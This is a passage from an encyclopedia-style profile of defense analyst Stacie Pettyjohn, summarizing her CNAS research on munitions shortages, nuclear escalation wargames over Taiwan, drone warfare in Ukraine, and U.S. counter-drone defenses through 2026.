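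The Stinger, a shoulder-fired antiaircraft missile, is an example. The United States gave Ukraine 1,600 of them, but production had stopped in 2003. Raytheon, the only manufacturer, began restarting its production line in spring 2022 and did not expect to have large numbers ready until late 2023 or 2024, according to CNAS (2022).

Pettyjohn and Dennis recommended contracts lasting several years, which would give companies predictable orders. Such contracts save some money, but they thought the main benefit was that an adversary would have less reason to expect to outlast a country whose factories are ready. The contracts also leave Congress and the armed services less free to change their budgets later. The Biden administration had asked for $30.6 billion for missiles and munitions for 2024 and was trying out the new contracts. Pettyjohn and Dennis welcomed this, but judged American stocks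 still too small even to blunt an initial Chinese invasion. They also found that arming Ukraine took little away from the defense of Taiwan, because the two needed mostly different weapons, with the exception of air defense missiles.

American forces used up those missiles quickly in the 2026 war against Iran. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, estimated how much of the prewar stocks they fired.

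| Munition | Use | Number fired | Share of prewar stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot PAC-3 | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | About 1,200 | 52% |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | About 200 | 52% |
| JASSM-ER | Striking distant targets from aircraft | About 1,100 | 42% |
| Tomahawk | Striking distant targets from ships and submarines | About 850 | 27% |

Replacing 850 Tomahawks at the old production rate of roughly 60 a year would take about 14 years. The Pentagon has since given Raytheon a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract to raise output to more than 1,000 a year, according to Schneider in *America's Systemic Munitions Shortfall*. At that rate, replacing 850 would take less than a year. But the projected wait between contract and first delivery is 34 months, according to *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* from the Center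 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

The shortage has already affected Asia. The Pentagon moved weapons from the region and from Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*. In May 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told Congress that the United States had paused arms sales to Taiwan to keep enough munitions for the Iran war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied the connection a few days later, according to Reason's *America Spent a Fortune Shooting Down Cheap Drones* (2026).

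CNAS has defense-industry donors, but the Iran war is separate evidence that Pettyjohn and Dennis were right about how slowly the United States can replace missiles. The war also exposed the weak point in Pettyjohn's 2021 testimony, which was that high-end deterrence required Washington to accept risks outside Asia and Europe. Washington instead fought a large war in the Middle East with weapons it would need against China. During the war, Pettyjohn and Philip Sheers warned in CNAS (2026) that interceptors would be even scarcer in a conflict with China, whose missile forces are much larger than Iran's.

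### Nuclear escalation

Pettyjohn and Dennis first studied nuclear escalation over Taiwan in CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023). They ran two games that differed mainly in the size of China's nuclear arsenal, about 700 warheads in one and more than 1,000 in the other. In one game, the team playing China used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland. Pettyjohn and Dennis still concluded that China would usually gain little from nuclear use early in a war, when it had plenty of conventional missiles, but they suspected that the pressure to use nuclear weapons would grow as the missiles ran out.

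Andrew Metrick, Sheers and Pettyjohn tested that suspicion in CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They set two tabletop exercises in the second month of a war over Taiwan, with China slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. In both, the designers had China hit several American military targets with nuclear weapons at the end of the first move, and the players then chose what to do for two or three turns.

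The theory was named the "conventional-nuclear crossfade" by Metrick and his co-authors. Early in a war, each side has many accurate conventional missiles, and using a nuclear weapon is a huge step. After weeks of fighting, the missiles are scarce, and one nuclear weapon can replace many of them. The targets may be ships at sea or bases on small islands, so a few nuclear explosions in the air above them could kill far fewer civilians than the same attacks would have in Cold War Germany. Leaders might therefore find limited nuclear use more tolerable. Metrick and his co-authors thought the two sides could keep exchanging small nuclear strikes without necessarily moving to all-out nuclear war.

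They judged the United States badly prepared for this. Missile submarines are hard to find, so they are poor for sending a visible warning. Bombers and fighters are easier to see, but they are vulnerable and needed for conventional missions. The players also disagreed sharply about how to retaliate. *Over the Brink* recommends talks with China, planning with Japan and Australia, and many more conventional munitions so that Washington does not depend on nuclear ones. It also recommends that the government consider a small number of nuclear-armed anti-ship weapons.

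That last proposal is the most disputed. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports a wargame study that found no evidence that a larger or more varied American arsenal would have improved deterrence. It argues that new weapons would take money from conventional forces and make the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons first, and that diplomacy would do more to stop China from using nuclear weapons to rescue a failing invasion. Metrick and his co-authors answer that without suitable weapons a president may be unable to respond effectively to a limited nuclear strike, and might give in.

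Other games suggest that limited exchanges are harder to control than *Over the Brink* implies. Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran an invasion game that included nuclear weapons 15 times for *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*. Three of the games ended with the United States and China destroying each other's cities after one side used nuclear weapons on the other's forces, according to Taipei Times (2024). The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to defeat. More nuclear anti-ship weapons would not obviously relieve that pressure, and could add to it by threatening the invasion fleet. Two exercises that began with a scripted nuclear strike are weak evidence for building more of these weapons. The case for more conventional missiles is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a nuclear exchange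 staying small.

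## Drones and autonomy since 2024, and her present role

Pettyjohn's work on drones, like her Taiwan wargames, grew out of concern about a possible war between the United States and China. A CNAS project on how drones might affect such a war began by examining three recent conflicts. The material on Ukraine was too extensive to fit into a comparison, so she turned it into a separate report with funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation. CNAS published it in February 2024.

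### Evolution or revolution in Ukraine

Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, divided the drones in the war into three types:

- Military drones, such as Russia's Orlan-10, fly further than most others and often resist jamming, but need specially trained crews.
- Commercial drones are mostly small quadcopters made for photographers, farmers and hobbyists. They are cheap and easy to fly.
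- Kamikaze drones crash into their targets. Some are purpose-built weapons. Others are first-person-view (FPV) racing drones, which cost about $400 and carry explosives, and which a pilot steers through video goggles.

The types overlap, since a kamikaze drone can have military or commercial origins, but they still help separate the drones that mattered from those that got the attention. The large Turkish TB2 was famous in the first weeks of the war but largely disappeared once Russia began using its air defenses properly. Small commercial drones spread to every level of both armies.

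Pettyjohn relied mainly on think-tank studies, press articles, and photos and videos from social media. She also interviewed American and NATO officials and experts on the two militaries, but did no field research in Ukraine. Almost all the videos show successful strikes, and both sides were using them as propaganda. She therefore used them to establish that a type of drone had attacked a type of target, not to estimate how often such attacks worked. This was sensible, but it left her without a success rate for the drones. Her argument that small drones could not replace artillery rested partly on physical limits. Pettyjohn (2024) pointed out in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that a standard American artillery shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carries about three.

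Pettyjohn found that drones over the front were working in stacks, rather than in the autonomous swarms described in headlines at the time. In a stack, one drone flies high and watches a wide area. When its operator notices something, a cheaper drone goes in to check whether it is an enemy unit worth attacking. Another drone gets the exact position, which its operator passes to an artillery crew or the pilot of a kamikaze drone, and a drone stays to see whether the strike worked. People make every handover, often by text message or phone, whereas drones in a swarm would coordinate among themselves. This reliance on people limits how many drones can be used, because each drone in a stack usually needs two operators.

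Drones had made it hard to gather troops for an attack without being seen and had made ordinary artillery much more accurate. Pettyjohn still called this an evolution rather than a revolution. She used a test from Andrew Krepinevich, a defense analyst who had worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. By his definition, a revolution in military affairs makes armed forces dramatically more effective, often by ten times or more, and makes older weapons and forms of organisation obsolete. Drones fell short because most had human pilots, few shared data widely, and their small size kept their effects local. Neither Russia nor Ukraine held an advantage for long, because both built many of their drones from parts anyone could buy. Ukrainians pioneered attacks with racing drones in early 2023, and Russia was copying them by that summer.

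Pettyjohn argued that drones might still reshape military doctrine and organisation and bring about a real revolution if they became more autonomous and more broadly connected with other weapons. She described Ukraine as "at best, the early stages of a revolution". In March 2024 she added that fully autonomous drones, then rare if they existed at all, could become more common within a year or two.

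In NCUO's *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, an adviser who had spent two years training Ukraine's armed forces rejected Pettyjohn's conclusion and insisted that the arrival of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats was a revolution. The adviser noted that her report had circulated widely in the US Air Force. The adviser's experience is good evidence of how much the fighting had changed, but whether that change was a revolution depends on how the word is defined.

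Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth agreed with the adviser. Like Pettyjohn, they relied on Krepinevich's work, from which they took four criteria: technological change, the evolution of military systems, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. A war can meet all four without making any army ten times more effective, so their test is easier to pass. Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, as Pettyjohn partly conceded when she called the question "in many ways" an academic debate. The debate continued in August 2026, when an article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, supported her view on the grounds that small drones had not made conventional militaries obsolete.

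By late 2025, Ukraine was fielding drones with software to recognise targets and coordinate strikes, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025). Its forces were also combining different types of drone with each other and with conventional weapons. Pettyjohn had said that such changes in autonomy and connection might bring a revolution in warfare. By her standard, though, the widespread use of a new technology is revolutionary only if armed forces also change how they fight and organise themselves. Ukraine has changed its military organisation too. President Zelensky announced a separate drone service in early 2024, which Pettyjohn wrote could be an early sign of a revolution. By July 2025, the service's commander was lecturing NATO on the weakness of the alliance's defences.

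Pettyjohn has changed her emphasis but appears to have kept her conclusion. In a 2025 *Expert Q&A* interview with The Cipher Brief, she said that small commercial drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", but only out to 10 or perhaps 20 kilometres. She still called them more a complement to other weapons than a replacement. By then, a Ukrainian drone unit had also told her that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission because older ones would need modifying again. CNAS's notice for a July 2026 podcast with her, *Why the US Is Losing the Drone War*, uses the phrase "revolution in cheap drones" but does not attribute it to her.

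### From Ukraine to Taiwan

The wider project ended in June 2024 with CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait*, which Pettyjohn wrote with Hannah Dennis, her co-author on munitions and nuclear escalation, and research assistant Molly Campbell. They compared the war in Ukraine with the fighting over Tripoli in 2019–20 and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They also compiled a dataset of countries' efforts since 1995 to obtain military drones, and ran a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using drones in a war over Taiwan.

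Production is the lesson from Ukraine that carries over best. Ukrainians kept finding new uses for drones, but Russia adapted quickly and built drones on a scale Ukraine could not match. Pettyjohn and her co-authors treated this as a warning to the United States, which was betting that it could out-innovate China. Some tactics also carry over, at least for Taiwan's own forces. They could use FPV drones against troops coming ashore, pair surveillance drones with artillery, and copy the explosive drone boats that, together with antiship missiles, had kept Russia's navy out of parts of the Black Sea.

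Distance is the main difference between Ukraine and a war over Taiwan. Most drones in Ukraine take off close to the front, while American forces would have to operate from far across the Pacific. They would need drones with long range and endurance, which inevitably cost more. The higher cost weakens the main attraction of drones, that an army can afford to lose them. As a compromise, CNAS proposed buying many "good enough" long-range drones and a few stealthy ones. It also suggested that Washington consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, since moving them there under fire would be dangerous, but warned that doing so carried a geostrategic risk.

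Autonomy looked more useful at sea than it had in Ukraine. Pettyjohn had already explained that software can recognise a ship on open water more easily than a hidden vehicle on a cluttered battlefield, and she and her co-authors recommended kamikaze drones with relatively simple autonomy for attacking an invasion fleet. But they judged that if China invaded at that time, its forces would be better placed to use drones than Taiwan's or America's. The Pentagon was trying to catch up through Replicator, a programme announced in August 2023 to produce thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. In her 2025 interview, Pettyjohn said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had made the new buying process lasting.

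### Protecting American forces

China's advantage made defense more urgent and led Pettyjohn to return to the subject of vulnerable bases, which she had studied at RAND. In September 2025, she and Campbell asked in *Countering the Swarm* whether the Pentagon was buying the right counter-drone defenses, what it had learned from recent fighting, and whether it was ready for China.

They traced spending from 2015 to 2025, with support from Obviant, a defense-data company. They counted anything that could help stop a drone, including Patriot missiles, so the totals are a poor measure of spending on defenses designed for small drones. Spending passed $11 billion in 2018, after Islamic State used small drones against American troops and their partners in Iraq, but much of the money went to expensive air and missile defenses. The Army's spending on small-drone defenses fell from $302 million in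 2019 to around $70 million in 2020 and 2021, when the threat seemed less urgent. It rose to $760 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Over the decade, the Pentagon also spent $3.3 billion on lasers and high-power microwaves without getting a fully operational weapon.

What the Pentagon did buy was often too expensive to use on cheap drones. A Shahed-136, an Iranian kamikaze drone, costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000. Pettyjohn and Campbell gave these prices for the weapons that might shoot it down:

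| Weapon | Cost per round |
| --- | --- |
| 20 mm gun round | $80 |
| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 |
| Stinger missile | $480,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | $4.2 million |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5.95 million |

The gun costs more to fire than it appears to, because the Army's 20 mm system fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Two seconds of fire would cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000, which is still less than the drone costs. The gun's drawback is its short range.

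The first of the two case studies covered the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the Army's 10th Mountain Division, which was defending eight bases in the Middle East when Iranian-backed militias began frequent attacks in October 2023. Between then and early February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones, although most of the soldiers who fired were not air-defense specialists. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect a drone, decide it was hostile and fire. The old software could require as many as 14 menus and clicks before a launch. At first the rules required visual or electronic identification, which took too long, so the brigade started treating an object as hostile if its position, speed, height and course matched those of an attacking drone.

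New prototypes that had easily beaten imitation drones in American tests all failed against real ones, and the soldiers depended on established guns and interceptors. The brigade also had so few Coyotes that it moved them between bases almost daily. Drones usually came only one or two at a time, and the largest attack consisted of five, 15 minutes apart. Even so, one drone killed three soldiers and injured 40 at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, in January 2024. Radar had detected it, but according to the final investigation, the crew dismissed the signal as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or trash.

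The second case was the Red Sea, where American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement between November 2023 and January 2025. No Houthi attack directly damaged an American warship, but the Navy used more than a billion dollars' worth of interceptors, including 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles. Navy leaders argued that cost was secondary when sailors' lives were at risk, which is hard to dispute for any single shot. Pettyjohn and Campbell were more worried about running out of missiles, since a ship cannot easily reload its missile tubes at sea. They suggested that the Navy save its best missiles for more dangerous threats and reconsider its practice of firing the longest-range weapon first, though this would leave fewer chances to hit each drone.

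Pettyjohn and Campbell then ran a tabletop exercise on how China might use drones in a long war over Taiwan. They concluded that China would probably launch large mixed attacks of drones and missiles, along with autonomous swarms, and that the United States could lose without much better defenses. This was only one exercise, but the Army had already struggled with far smaller attacks in the Middle East.

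They mainly recommended layers of different weapons rather than one new weapon, since each has gaps that another can cover. They wanted every unit, not just air-defense specialists, to be able to protect itself. They also called for large stocks of cheap interceptors, more shelters and nets, tougher testing, and more investment in microwave weapons. They proposed using AI to combine data from different sensors, identify threats and help commanders match weapons to targets, because a crew working through targets one by one would be too slow against a swarm.

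Speeding up identification can also speed up mistakes. At Tower 22, the crew failed to treat a hostile drone as a threat. In the Red Sea, American forces made the opposite error and shot down one of their own F/A-18 fighters. Pettyjohn and Campbell wanted software that could automatically tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It would have to reduce both kinds of error, and people would have little time to check its results during a large attack.

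### El Paso

*Countering the Swarm* did not cover drone defense inside the United States, where several agencies share responsibility and the law restricts who may bring down a drone. The subject became hard to avoid in February 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for several hours. The Trump administration blamed drones flown by Mexican cartels, while press reports pointed to poor coordination over a counter-drone laser.

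Pettyjohn and Campbell responded with a commentary, *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War*. According to CNAS (2026), they blamed the Army's decision to give up short-range air defenses after the Cold War, and said the Pentagon's efforts since then had lacked scale and urgency. The argument fits their spending analysis well, but El Paso is weaker support, because more interceptors would not settle which agency may use them or who must warn the airlines. Pettyjohn had raised this problem in 2025, when she told The Cipher Brief that aviation officials, Homeland Security and local authorities still had to work out how to respond. She expected domestic defenses to rely on methods such as lasers and microwaves, to limit the danger from explosions and falling debris.

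### Swarms and the testing of military AI

In the same article, Pettyjohn described a true swarm as a group of drones that decide together how to change their plan, with no human involved. If the swarm met unexpected air defenses, it might send some drones to draw fire so that others could reach the target. She said the United States was not ready for such swarms. Microwave weapons were the only emerging technology that showed promise for stopping them, but these weapons have a very short range, need a lot of power, and can damage friendly electronics. She saw them as a last layer of defense, after other weapons had thinned out the attack. In an August 2025 test, a microwave system brought down 49 quadcopters at once. The result is encouraging, but the test was staged, and Pettyjohn and Campbell had learned to distrust successes of that kind.

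Early swarms may already be in use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. This partly meets the condition Pettyjohn set in 2024, but groups of eight are far smaller than the mass attacks she expects from China.

Pettyjohn is cautious about claims of full autonomy. She noted that a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or software chose the target, and that manufacturers exaggerate, as the Russian maker of the Lancet-3 kamikaze drone did. She was relaxed about software that guides a drone to a target a human has already picked, because other weapons have done this for years. She expected autonomy beyond that to develop gradually, with AI suggesting targets, people checking them, and soldiers learning how far to trust the system.

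That trust depends on testing, and the failed prototypes in the Middle East show that an easy test can mislead. The Defense Program addressed testing in its AI initiative of March 2025. On 13 March, CNAS published *Safe and Effective*, a report by Pettyjohn's colleague Josh Wallin on how the Pentagon tests and evaluates AI and autonomous systems.

### Current post

As of December 2026, Pettyjohn is still a senior fellow at CNAS and director of its Defense Program. During the 2026 war with Iran, she discussed Iran's Shahed-136 in an interview for *How Low-Cost Drones Are Used in Modern Military Strikes*. In a May interview, *Numbers Matter*, she was asked whether massed drones could undermine the way the United States plans to fight. She also teaches a graduate course on wargaming at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to her CNAS biography.

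The same biography lists her as chair of the Total Force Integration Subcommittee of the Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the defense secretary. The subcommittee deals with how active-duty and reserve forces work together. But *Countering the Swarm* says she "recently chaired" it. The biography's list of recent work appears to stop in 2024, so she had probably left the position by September 2025.

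Pettyjohn's co-authors have changed with her subjects. Campbell has been her main co-author on drones since the two of them worked with Dennis on Taiwan, and Philip Sheers wrote with her about munitions during the Iran war. Her latest report, *Charting the New Nuclear Age*, written with Carlton Haelig and Natasha Lander Finch, came out on 22 October 2026. It deals with the prospect of the United States facing two nuclear rivals of comparable strength.
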